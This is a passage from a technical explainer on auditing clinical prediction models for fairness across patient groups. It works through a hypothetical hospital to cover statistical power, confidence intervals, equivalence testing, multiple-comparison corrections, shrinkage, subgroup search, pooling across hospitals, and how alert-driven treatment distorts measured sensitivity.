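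All of these measures depend on the outcome label being correct. When the label is suspect, as with the care-management algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need, Matos and colleagues suggest comparing something that does not depend on it, such as the share of each group that the model flags. However, a perfect model will fail this comparison if one group really has events at twice the rate of another, because it will flag twice the share of that group.

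## Statistical power in small subgroups

In the hypothetical hospital, sensitivity is 80% in group A and 70% in group B (14 of 20 events). The precision of each figure depends on the number of events, not the total number of patients, so group B's figure is imprecise because it is based on only 20 events.

### Intervals around the sensitivity and the gap

A 95% confidence interval is a range of true values compatible with the data. If auditors repeated the same audit many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. A good choice for a proportion is the Wilson interval. If the model flagged a share p of n events, and z = 1.96, the interval is

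[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For group B's 14 of 20 events, this gives an interval of 48.1% to 85.5%, which includes group A's 80%. Group A's interval, from 500 events, is 76.3% to 83.3%. Combining the two, the interval for the gap runs from 6 percentage points in group B's favour to 32 percentage points against it.

The false positive rates, 15% in group B and 10% in group A, are much more certain because most patients do not have the event. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The hospital therefore has good evidence of a 5-point gap in false positive rates, but very little evidence about the apparent 10-point gap in sensitivity.

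### How many events an audit needs

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a true gap of a given size. For two groups with the same number of events, the standard formula for the events needed in each is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B))]² / (p_A − p_B)².

p_A and p_B are the true sensitivities and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Detecting a difference between sensitivities of 80% and 70% requires about 293 events in each group. Because the gap is squared in the denominator, detecting a gap half as large requires roughly four times as many events.

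Group A already has 500 events, so group B needs fewer than 293. When the groups differ in size, auditors can solve this equation for n_B:

1.96√(p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)) + 0.84√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B) = p_A − p_B,

where p̄ is now the sensitivity in both groups together. The answer is about 200 events. At an event rate of 5%, that means 4,000 patients in group B, and the hospital has 400. If those 400 patients came from one year, the audit would need ten years of data. With the present 20 events, it would detect a true 10-point gap less than a quarter of the time.

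The same equation gives the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true gap that the audit would detect with 80% power.

| Events in group B | Patients needed at a 5% event rate | 95% interval if the model flags 70% | Minimum detectable difference from group A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 400 | 48% to 85% | 28 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 56% to 81% | 18 points |
| 100 | 2,000 | 60% to 78% | 13 points |
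| 200 | 4,000 | 63% to 76% | 10 points |

These figures assume that every event comes from a different patient. If a few patients account for many of the events, the same number of events provides less information.

Assessing calibration also requires many patients. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) discuss a rule of thumb that testing a model on new data requires at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. They treat it only as a starting point, because precision also depends on other factors, such as the spread of predicted risks. To show the danger of small samples, they simulated 100 tests of a covid-19 model, each on 100 patients, about 43 of whom had the event. Although the simulated model was perfectly calibrated, the observed risk on the curves ranged from about 0 to 30% for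 patients with a predicted risk below 5%.

### Limits of detection

Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) call this the "no-power" zone in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* and calculate where it ends. Their analysis (reprinted in Ferrara's *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026) is about the share of each group that receives a favourable decision. If 10% of all patients get a place in a care programme, a group that gets no places needs at least 35 members for that result to be significant. This matches a simple calculation, because the chance that 35 patients all miss out is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%, which is the limit in each direction for a two-sided test at the 5% level.

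The same reasoning applies to sensitivity. If the model catches 80% of events elsewhere, it will miss both events in a group of two 4% of the time (0.2²) by chance. A group with two events therefore cannot provide significant evidence of lower sensitivity.

Being above this limit does not make detection likely. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) includes a simulation with a planted 15-point gap in sensitivity, which was 85% in a very large reference group and 70% in the small groups.

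| Approximate events in the small group | Share of tests that detected the gap |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 30 | 52% |
| 80 | 85% |
| 120 | 95% |

With five events, the test detected the gap barely more than 5% of the time, which is its expected false-alarm rate. The figures apply only to this gap and this reference group, and detecting a smaller gap would require more events.

*KAISEN* provides an example with synthetic data for 16 diseases. The equalized odds difference between age groups averaged 0.11 and was not significant for any disease. However, the smallest age group had only about 30 events, which put the minimum detectable difference at 0.33, three times the observed gap. The lack of significance is therefore not evidence that the model treated age groups equally. Across 15 patient attributes, the ratio of the gap to its minimum detectable difference was a better predictor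 of how often the gap would be significant than the gap alone (rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.56).

However, *KAISEN*'s floor is a rough guide. The gap by disability was 0.095, below its floor of 0.17, yet it was significant for all 16 diseases. One reason is that the formula uses the smaller group's size for both groups, which makes the floor too high when the other group is large.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* advises treating a group as unresolved when the test finds no difference. A hospital can collect more data, merge some groups, or look for other kinds of evidence, such as which inputs the model uses and how staff make decisions with it.

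### Intersectional subgroups

Suppose 100 of the 400 patients in group B are women over 75. Five of these women had the event, and the model flagged three of the five. The observed sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval of 23% to 88%. An exact test, which does not rely on large-sample approximations, would show a significant difference from group A only if the model had flagged one or none of the five. If the true sensitivity for these women were 70%, the test would show a significant difference about 3% of the time.

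Detecting a 10-point gap still takes about 200 events, however the auditors define the group. At a 5% event rate, the hospital would need 4,000 women over 75 in group B, forty times as many as it has. It would need fewer if events were more common among older patients, as they often are.

The number of groups also grows quickly as attributes are combined. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combines three attributes with two values each, one with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which makes 2,592 groups. The hypothetical hospital's 520 events would average about one for every five groups.

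Dividing a large dataset by even a single attribute can leave few patients in some groups. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* describes 20,413 patients in a study of acute kidney injury, of whom 508 were Asian. A random sample of 511 patients, the minimum one standard method recommends for developing the model, would include about 13 Asian patients, and only some would have the injury.

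### Intervals that fail in small groups

The simplest interval for a proportion, the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). If the model flags all five events in a group, p is 1 and the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval for the same result is 57% to 100%.

This false certainty also distorts tests that divide a gap by its estimated standard error. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* compared such a test statistic with a more stable one on US census data. The two usually agreed in groups with at least 30 positive cases, but in about a tenth of groups with fewer than 10, the first was at least 37 times as large.

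For AUC, most software uses a confidence interval based on DeLong's method, which estimates uncertainty from how patients with and without the event rank against each other. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) note that this interval has very poor coverage in small samples, meaning that it contains the true AUC much less often than it should. It also fails when a model perfectly separates patients with the event from those without it (an AUC of 1). Their toolbox for comparing performance between subgroups, *meval*, switches to a method by Newcombe in both cases and uses Wilson intervals for sensitivity.

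Sutariya and Petersen set their cut-off for a small sample at 50 patients, whether or not those patients had the event. A group of 400 patients would therefore still get a DeLong confidence interval for its AUC even if only 20 of them had the event. Auditors of rare events may want to check that interval against a second method, such as the bootstrap, which recalculates the AUC on many random resamples of the patients. Some resamples may contain no events, which leaves the AUC undefined, so Sutariya and Petersen resample patients with and without the event separately when data are scarce.

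### Why a non-significant gap is not evidence of equality

Comparing 14 out of 20 with 400 out of 500 gives a p-value of about 0.28, so the 10-point gap is not significant. The same data are also compatible with a gap of 32 points, so this result does not show that the model is fair. If auditors treated a non-significant gap as proof of fairness, a hospital could pass its audit by collecting less data.

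Some published studies mistakenly treat a nonsignificant difference between groups as evidence of fairness. *Easy ensemble classifier-group and intersectional fairness and threshold (EEC-GIFT)*, a study of eligibility rules for lung cancer screening, compared sensitivity between Black and White participants. It counted a rule as fair whenever the difference was not significant at the 5% level, although it also planned to report the size of the difference.

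An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, recommend it for clinical AI. Auditors choose a margin, the largest gap they would accept, and assume that the true gap is at least that large unless the data rule this out. They calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap and conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The level is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end of the interval.

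With a margin of 10 points, the hypothetical hospital fails this test because its 90% interval runs from 4 points in group B's favour to 29 points against group B.

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, instead assume that the gap is within an acceptable limit and declare a violation only if the data rule that out. All three tests are inconclusive here.

| Test | What auditors assume unless the data rule it out | Result for group B |
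| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary significance test | There is no gap | Not ruled out |
| Tolerance test | Sensitivity is at most 10 points lower than in group A | Not ruled out |
| Equivalence test | The gap is at least 10 points in one direction | Not ruled out |

With so few events, the starting assumption determines whether the model passes. Himmelreich and colleagues also show this for a minimum standard that every group must meet. Their "optimist" accepts a model unless the data show that it falls below the standard, while their "pessimist" accepts it only if the data show that it exceeds the standard. By their formulas, a model that detects 14 of 20 cases would satisfy the optimist for any minimum sensitivity up to 87%, but the pessimist only up to 53%. The pessimist's approach is easier to defend for a sepsis alert, where a missed case can be fatal, but the model would fail in almost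 every small group. Tang and colleagues suggest a separate, more sensitive test for early warning, which accepts more false alarms to miss fewer violations.

Equivalence tests also need large samples. If the model's true sensitivity were 80% in both groups, group B would need about 190 events for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 10 points. With a margin of 5 points, no number of events in group B would be enough, because group A's 500 events are too few.

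Watson and colleagues calculated the sample sizes needed to show equivalent sensitivity in two groups, defined as one group's sensitivity being between 0.80 and 1.25 times the other's. They assumed that true sensitivity was 75% in both groups and that a quarter of patients were in the disadvantaged group. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence, a study needs about 1,200 patients if 25% have the event, 3,100 if 10% do and 30,700 if 1% do. They also considered a study of models that detect a gene mutation in lung cancer. About 90 of its 1,465 patients were of Asian ancestry, and around a quarter of all patients had the mutation. The study had high power to show equivalent specificity between Asian and European patients, but little or none to show equivalent sensitivity.

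A ratio can make a large gap look acceptable. Sensitivities of 75% and 90% have a ratio of 0.83, which is inside the margin, but the same model misses 25% of events in one group and 10% in the other, a ratio of 2.5. A margin in percentage points avoids this inconsistency.

The range of 0.80 to 1.25 comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US employment law, where a breach was only ever a reason to start an investigation. Watson and colleagues use the range to allow comparison with other work, and say that a real margin should be a clinical and ethical decision. In *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, the clinical leaders responsible for introducing the model chose the same range before the analysis, and the researchers also tried a stricter one. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* used a much narrower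 margin of 2 percentage points of accuracy. Because readers may disagree with these choices, *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends publishing the 90% interval beside the margin so that readers can apply their own margin.

### Testing many groups

If auditors run 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a model that works equally well for everyone, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Two common corrections begin by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. The Holm method limits the chance of any false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses, limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. The example below applies both methods at the 5% level to invented p-values for five groups.

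| p-value | Holm limit | Flagged by Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Flagged by Benjamini–Hochberg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | 0.010 | Yes |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.020 | Yes |
| 0.020 | 0.017 | No | 0.030 | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.025 | No | 0.040 | Yes |
| 0.600 | 0.050 | No | 0.050 | No |

Holm stops at the first p-value above its limit. Benjamini–Hochberg finds the largest p-value within its limit and flags that group and every group with a smaller p-value. Benjamini–Hochberg suits an audit meant to decide which groups deserve a closer look, since a false alarm then leads only to some further work.

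Corrections for multiple testing reduce power. With 20 tests, the Holm correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0025, and detecting a difference between 80% and 70% sensitivity at that level takes about 558 events in each group instead of 293. Running fewer tests limits this loss. Comparing every pair among ten groups takes 45 tests, but comparing each group only with the patients outside it, as Sutariya and Petersen do, takes ten.

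Auditors who look at the results first and test only the biggest gap still need to correct for multiple comparisons. They chose that gap because it was extreme, so an uncorrected p-value would exaggerate the evidence. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter* (2026), an audit of content moderation, deals with this by testing every pair of groups and applying the Holm correction to all the tests.

### Why the largest gap is usually too large

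Many audits report the difference between the best and worst groups. This figure tends to be too high because chance raises some groups' results and lowers others', and the difference is taken between the extremes. If ten groups each have 20 events and the same true sensitivity of 80%, the average difference between the highest and lowest measured sensitivity is about 27 points. Even with only two such groups, the average difference is about 10 points, as large as the one between groups A and B.

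Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in all six summaries they examined, including the largest gap, the average deviation and the variance between groups. It can make a model look less fair by language than by age merely because there are more languages than age bands. For the variance, they give the exact error:

expected measured variance = true variance + average of the groups' squared standard errors.

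Auditors can therefore subtract an estimate of the last term from the measured variance. In the hypothetical hospital, the measured variance between groups A and B is 0.0050 and the estimate to subtract is 0.0054. The result is negative, so auditors set it to zero, meaning that chance could account for the whole difference.

An ordinary bootstrap does not correct for chance variation in small groups' results, because resampling adds a second layer of it. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with equal true performance and an average of about 50 people each. The 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance in performance between groups never contained the true value of zero. When the groups did differ, the intervals contained the true value only 10% to 15% of the time. Correcting for both layers raised the figure to between 93% and nearly 100% in every scenario.

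The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then compared its sensitivity across racial and age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by race and age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

Some auditors reduce the bias by leaving out groups below a minimum size. Lum and colleagues object that this may further marginalise already marginalised people, because nobody then checks how the model performs for them. Auditors can instead keep small groups and report their uncertainty intervals and event counts, or use methods that borrow information from larger groups.

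## Estimating performance in very small groups and finding overlooked ones

Group B had only 20 events. Auditors can make its estimate more stable by also using evidence from other groups, earlier years and other hospitals, if they are willing to assume the model works similarly for those patients and for group B.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage moves a small group's measured performance part of the way towards a figure that is plausible given other evidence. The new estimate has some bias, so it would be off on average over many repeated audits, but it varies less from one audit to the next.

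For sensitivity, the simplest version starts from a beta distribution, which expresses how plausible each possible sensitivity is before auditors look at the group's data. This starting point is called the prior. A Beta(a, b) prior has the same effect as adding a imaginary flagged events and b imaginary missed ones. If the model flagged x of n real events, the estimate is

(a + x) / (a + b + n).

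Suppose the auditors expect group B to resemble group A, where sensitivity is 80%, but give that expectation the weight of only 10 events. The prior is then Beta(8, 2), and the estimated sensitivity for group B is (8 + 14)/(10 + 20), or 73.3%, though this figure depends on the choice of prior.

| Prior | Equivalent to adding | Estimate for group B | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta(1, 1), or "flat" | 2 events, 50% flagged | 68.2% | 48% to 85% |
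| Beta(6, 4) | 10 events, 60% flagged | 66.7% | 49% to 82% |
| Beta(8, 2) | 10 events, 80% flagged | 73.3% | 56% to 87% |
| Beta(80, 20) | 100 events, 80% flagged | 78.3% | 71% to 85% |
| Beta(400, 100) | All of group A's events | 79.6% | 76% to 83% |

With all of group A's events added, the estimate is the overall sensitivity of the two groups together, the figure that hid the gap. Its narrow interval comes almost entirely from group A's patients. Even the flat prior pulls the estimate towards 50%, which makes the gap slightly larger.

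Shrinkage reduces error when a group's true sensitivity is close to the prior mean, which is 80% for Beta(8, 2), and can increase it when the true sensitivity is far from that mean. If group B's true sensitivity is 70%, the typical error is 10.2 percentage points for the raw figure and 7.6 for the Beta(8, 2) estimate. If it is 50%, the typical errors are 11.2 and 12.5 points. Shrinkage therefore works worst for groups in which the model performs very poorly, which are the groups auditors most need to find. Auditors who use shrinkage should choose the prior before they see the results, and report the raw figure and the number of events beside the adjusted figure.

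Auditors can also let the data set the amount of shrinkage, an approach known as empirical Bayes. The estimate for a group with raw figure Z is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (Z − m),

where m is the average across groups, τ² is the variance of true performance between groups and σ² is the sampling variance of this group's figure. The more the groups truly differ, the more a group's own data count. But estimating τ² takes many groups, and the hypothetical hospital has two. The formulas that Herlihy and colleagues use would give group B's own data a weight of only 9% and an estimate of 78%. The correction for chance variation in the previous section put τ² at zero, which would give group B's own data no weight at all.

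Himmelreich and colleagues accept that Bayesian models may estimate fairness metrics more accurately than raw figures. They still prefer confidence intervals because they want to ask separately what the data show and how much risk of error is acceptable.

### Structured regression

With more groups, auditors can be more selective about which ones they borrow data from. An estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can draw on data from other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. Herlihy and colleagues do this with a regression in which each group, rather than each patient, is one data point.

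1. **Inputs.** Auditors compute the raw figure Z_a for every group a. They describe each group by its race, age band and sex, by the exact combination of the three, and by clinical averages such as the number of earlier hospital stays.
2. **Model.** They assume that true performance is θ₀ + θ·φ_a, where φ_a is the list of features and θ holds their coefficients. They then choose the coefficients that minimise

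   Σ_a (1/σ_a²)(θ₀ + θ·φ_a − Z_a)² + λ Σ_j |θ_j|.

Dividing by the variance σ_a² gives noisy groups less influence, and a lasso penalty, weighted by λ, pushes coefficients towards zero. The estimates range from each group's raw figure when λ is zero to the same average for all groups when λ is very large. Auditors choose a value in between by cross-validation, fitting the model on nine tenths of the data, checking it on the rest, and repeating this ten times. Ordinary bootstrap intervals are too narrow here because the estimates are deliberately biased, so Herlihy and colleagues use a special bootstrap that fits a second regression with a penalty only on the features that the lasso dropped. An F-test checks whether adding features such as race, age and sex explains the differences between groups better than a simpler model does. Auditors leave the indicators for exact combinations out of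 this test because they would fit the data perfectly.

Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on a readmission model they had trained. The data covered diabetes patients at 130 US hospitals over ten years. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population, so they knew the true performance in each of 32 groups. They then drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions from this population. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 admissions in a sample, and there were only six admissions of Hispanic women over 80.

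Structured regression was substantially more accurate than the raw figures across six performance measures, with the greatest improvement in groups of 25 or fewer. Two much simpler shrinkage methods, one of them empirical Bayes, were nearly as accurate. Structured regression tended to be best in the small groups, and empirical Bayes was marginally better in the large ones. The main advantage of structured regression is that it provides intervals. These contained the true value about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones, though that is not enough to make estimates reliable for a group with only a handful of events.

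The method did not find a difference between groups in sensitivity, AUC or positive predictive value. For sensitivity, where the intervals stayed wide, Herlihy and colleagues attribute this to small samples. Differences in false positive rate and accuracy were clear and remained after the model adjusted for the clinical features.

The goodness-of-fit test can also mislead. In one simulation, Herlihy and colleagues made the differences between groups depend only on the patients' number of diagnoses, but the test found a highly significant interaction between race and age, wrongly suggesting that performance was worse for some combinations than race and age separately would explain. The same thing happened with speech recognition data consisting of 4,282 recordings of only 105 people. Treating the recordings as independent produced a significant interaction between race and gender, which disappeared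 when the researchers averaged each speaker's results first. Hospital auditors face the same problem with patients who are admitted several times.

In the same speech data, the regression pulled the estimated error rate for Black men, the worst-served group, towards the average. Estimates can become more accurate on average across many groups while the estimate for an unusual group gets worse, so the caution about simple priors applies here too.

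### A test that changes with group size

The size-adaptive test that Ferrara and colleagues proposed in 2025 is a rule for choosing between two ways of testing a gap. For sensitivity, the choice depends on the numbers of flagged and missed events inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, auditors use a Wald test, which divides the gap by its estimated standard error. If any count is lower, they use a Bayesian test with a flat prior. In its default form, the method does not borrow information from related groups.

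Group B has only six missed events, so the hospital uses the Bayesian test. A computer draws thousands of plausible pairs of sensitivities, given the data and the prior, and calculates the gap for each pair. The middle 95% of these gaps runs from 32 points against group B to 6 points in its favour. This range includes zero, so the test does not flag a violation. The result matches the ordinary interval from the previous section, as expected, because the hospital has no new information about group B.

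The benefit is clearer in even smaller groups. Ferrara and colleagues tested a model that predicts high incomes from US census data. For a group of two people, the Wald interval for the gap was implausibly narrow, from −20.4 to −19.2 points, and the bootstrap gave the same interval. The flat prior gave −19 to +49 points. But priors built from the training data gave very different intervals, such as −24 to +1, so with two people the result depends largely on the prior. In a group of 210, all the methods agreed to within about a point.

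Structured regression estimates each group's performance better, which helps auditors decide where to look next. The size-adaptive test is the safer basis for publicly claiming that a model treats a group differently, but Ferrara and colleagues tried it only on data about income, reoffending, credit and school grades.

### Pooling years and hospitals

A more direct remedy is to collect more events. Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 200 events in group B, which ten hospitals with 20 events each could supply. Each hospital can count its flagged events, missed events, false alarms and correct non-flags in each group, and share only those counts instead of patient records. The totals are enough to calculate sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. They are not enough to calculate AUC, but hospitals can approximate it by also counting patients with and without the event in each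 band of scores.

A very small count, such as one death in a small ethnic group, may identify a person. Data-sharing agreements often suppress such counts, but this kind of audit needs them. Encrypted addition can get round this by revealing only the total of the counts.

Pooling assumes that the model performs the same way across all the pooled data, which there is good reason to doubt. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which Epic's sepsis model performed differently between hospitals, and worse where sepsis and cancer were more common and patients had more other illnesses. The following example shows what can go wrong when a model performs differently at two hospitals but neither has a gap between groups.

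| | Group A, flagged | Group B, flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital 1 | 360 of 400 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hospital 2 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Pooled | 420 of 500 (84%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |

The pooled gap of 18 points arises only because most group B patients went to the hospital where the model works badly. Comparing the groups within each hospital and then averaging the gaps gives the correct gap of zero. This method requires separate counts from each hospital, so encryption that reveals only a grand total would hide the problem.

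Pooling can also hide a failure at one hospital. If the model catches 80% of group B's events at nine hospitals and 40% at the tenth, the pooled figure is 76%, which would wrongly reassure the tenth hospital. Testing whether the hospitals differ is worthwhile, but the test has little power with 20 events at each. A compromise is to shrink each hospital's figure towards the pooled one and publish both.

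Performance may also change over the years being pooled, so auditors should at least avoid combining events from before and after a change in model version or threshold.

### Searching for groups that nobody listed

A model may also perform poorly for patients whom no one thought of as a group, such as people with both anaemia and lung disease. Search programs look for these groups by checking which combinations of recorded characteristics have a concentration of the model's errors. The number of combinations grows so fast with the number of characteristics that most programs take shortcuts instead of trying every one.

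A search through many small groups will find apparent performance differences even when none exist. Suppose a model detects 80% of events in every group, and a program examines 1,000 separate groups with 20 events each. By chance alone, two or three of those groups should show a sensitivity of 50% or less. These differences would be statistically significant in an ordinary test on the same data, but in new patients from the same groups, sensitivity would return to about 80%.

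*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) recommends splitting the data. Auditors use one part to find candidate groups, for example by fitting a decision tree that predicts where the model makes errors and treating each final branch as a group. They then test those groups on the other part, using the Benjamini–Hochberg method. An even split leaves a group with 20 events only about 10 for the test. A hospital that can wait could instead search this year's data and test on next year's.

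Splitting is unnecessary if the auditors' margin of error already covers every group that the search could have returned. Cherian and Candès obtain such a margin with a bootstrap:

- Resample the patients many times.
- In each resample, measure how far every group's gap moves from its original value, and keep only the largest move, scaled for group size.
- Use the 95th percentile of these largest moves to set the margin for all groups at once.

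In large samples, the procedure has a 95% chance of getting every one-sided bound right, including the bound for whichever group looks worst. It accounts for overlap between groups, so its bounds are tighter than those from a correction that treats each group as a separate test. It also works for infinite collections, such as every possible age range, as long as auditors define the collection in advance. The bounds are looser than they would be for a single group chosen beforehand.

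The guarantee weakens in small samples. In simulations, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held 88% to 91% of the time with 1,600 cases but only 82% to 84% with 100. Cherian and Candès also applied their flagging method to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Earlier work had shown a high false positive rate for Black defendants. When Cherian and Candès flagged groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 points above average, they picked out nearly every group of defendants under 25, so age mattered as well as race.

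### A search in hospital records

AFISP, a clinical method developed by Subbaswamy and colleagues, works backwards from the patients for whom a model performs worst. They tested it on a model that predicts whether patients on ordinary wards will deteriorate, using data from 60,998 stays at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. The model was their own re-creation of one used at 19 other hospitals, so the results do not measure the original's performance.

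AFISP first uses 91 characteristics chosen by the auditors to estimate how large the model's errors tend to be for each kind of patient. It then selects the share of the data with the largest estimated errors. AUC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5%. The researchers set a minimum acceptable AUC of 0.944, which was the AUC of a simpler model, and found that the worst 10% fell below it. A second program then described the patients in that 10% using rules with up to three characteristics.

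This produced 13 groups. The lowest AUC was 0.81, in a group of 562 patients with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the groups combined several characteristics, so checking one characteristic at a time would not have identified those exact groups. But the groups overlap heavily, and eight involve lung disease or respiratory failure. An exhaustive search of 34,716 combinations found 748 poorly served groups, including all 13. In simulations with one planted group, the exhaustive search found it 95% of the time and AFISP found it 83% of the time, but AFISP was much faster when there were many characteristics.

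Subbaswamy and colleagues searched for rules and tested them on the same 60,998 stays. They corrected for testing several rules, but not for the search that produced them. For anaemia and lung disease this probably matters little, since the 95% interval (0.78 to 0.84) is far below 0.944. The milder findings are less secure. For patients with lung disease and no infection, the interval reaches 0.95, above the minimum, yet the reported p-value is below 0.0001. The p-value is probably that low because the test treated 100 bootstrap resamples as 100 new sets of patients. The list is best treated as hypotheses for the next audit.

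### Audits by clinical group

Auditors can often avoid searching for overlooked groups by asking clinicians which patients differ medically. *FAMEWS*, by Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, describes a free tool for auditing early-warning systems in intensive care. The tool compares patients by reason for admission and surgical status as well as by age and sex. It also checks how early alarms come, because an alarm ten minutes before a crisis is less useful than one ten hours before.

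Hoche and colleagues give the example of a research model that predicts circulatory failure up to 12 hours ahead, tested on 5,086 Swiss patients. It caught 48% of events in patients admitted for neurological reasons, about 35 percentage points less than in everyone else, and its alarms for them came latest. The model's AUC was slightly higher for neurological patients than for others, so an audit that compared only AUC would have missed this. Hoche and colleagues suspect that the outcome label is the cause, because it depends partly on blood pressure, which was much higher in neurological patients.

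Only 92 neurological patients had an event, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. If each patient had one event, the 95% confidence interval around the 48% figure would run from 38% to 58%. The tool's own p-values are unreliable because it recalculates each measure on 100 resamples, then compares the 100 values for one group with the 100 values for everyone else. Drawing more resamples shrinks the p-value even though the number of patients stays the same. For example, the model caught 79.3% of events in men and 81.6% in women. The tool gives this difference a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻²⁰, while a simple comparison of the 780 men and 393 women who had events gives about 0.3.

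Roller and colleagues, whose model for predicting deaths in intensive care did worse for Black patients, also audited two German models by clinical group. One predicts whether a transplanted kidney will fail within 360 days. Its AUC was 0.98 for patients with a living donor and 0.93 for those with a deceased donor. The other sorts ambulance patients by urgency. It identified 67% of the most urgent cases among patients with no recorded age, compared with 86% overall.

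Few audits would list "age missing" as a group, although a missing age may indicate a chaotic arrival or a patient who cannot speak. But the dataset contained only six patients of unknown age in the most urgent category. The model recognised four of them, and the 95% interval for that proportion runs from 30% to 90%. Roller and colleagues call their choice of groups exploratory, which matters because results for small groups can be very uncertain. In their intensive-care results, Hispanic patients had the highest area under the precision-recall curve, at 0.77, but only eight of them had died, and the interval ran from 0.43 to 0.99.

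## How use of the model alters the data, and how audits are repeated

An audit compares a model's flags with the events in the record. Once staff see the flags, their response changes which events happen and which get detected, and this effect may be larger for one group than for another.

### When treatment prevents the event

If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and this prevents sepsis, the record shows an alert but no sepsis, so auditors count a correct warning as a false alarm. Measured sensitivity also falls, because treatment prompted by alerts reduces the number of sepsis cases only among patients the model flagged.

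In this invented example, 100 patients in each group would have the event if nobody treated them. The model's true sensitivity is 80% in group A and 70% in group B, as in the hypothetical hospital, but staff respond better to alerts about patients in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would have the event if untreated | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 70 |
| Events that treatment then prevents | 40 | 10 |
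| Events in the record | 60 | 90 |
| Of these, flagged | 40 | 60 |
| Measured sensitivity | 67% | 67% |

The 10-point gap has disappeared from the data. In general, if s is the true sensitivity and e the share of flagged events that treatment prevents,

measured sensitivity = s(1 − e) / (1 − s × e).

Here e is 1/2 in group A and 1/7 in group B. If true sensitivity were 80% in both groups, the same responses would lower measured sensitivity to 67% in group A and 77% in group B, so the model would look worse in group A even though it had helped those patients more.

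There is some evidence that alerts change outcomes. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of alerts that automatically called a hospital's rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse. The team went out more often and fewer inpatients died, though this association doesn't prove that the alerts prevented deaths.

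An alert can also produce the event it predicts. Some outcome labels include a call to the rapid response team or a transfer to intensive care, so if the alert itself calls the team, every alert counts as correct. Worse, a model may wrongly predict death for patients in one group. If doctors then withhold treatment and the patients die, the model looks accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues therefore want hospitals to judge models by their effects on decisions and patients' outcomes as well as by accuracy.

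### Cases that nobody diagnoses

An outcome label can be wrong for everyone in a group, as when the cost of care is used to measure the need for care. It can also be missing because nobody ran the test, and a model's flags affect who gets tested. Suppose a model flags 70 of 100 true cases, and every flag leads to a test that confirms the case. Doctors find 15 of the 30 cases the model missed and never diagnose the rest. The record then contains 85 cases, 70 of them flagged, so measured sensitivity is 82% instead of 70%. If doctors diagnosed every case in a second group, where sensitivity was 80%, the model would appear slightly more sensitive in the first group, even though it misses a larger share of cases there.

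The distortion depends on whether a flag makes diagnosis more likely. Let d₁ be the share of flagged cases that doctors diagnose and d₀ the share of unflagged cases:

measured sensitivity = s × d₁ / [s × d₁ + (1 − s) × d₀].

When d₁ and d₀ are equal, the measured sensitivity is correct, even if doctors find only half of all cases. But if they find only half, 35 of the 70 correct flags would count as false alarms, which lowers the measured positive predictive value.

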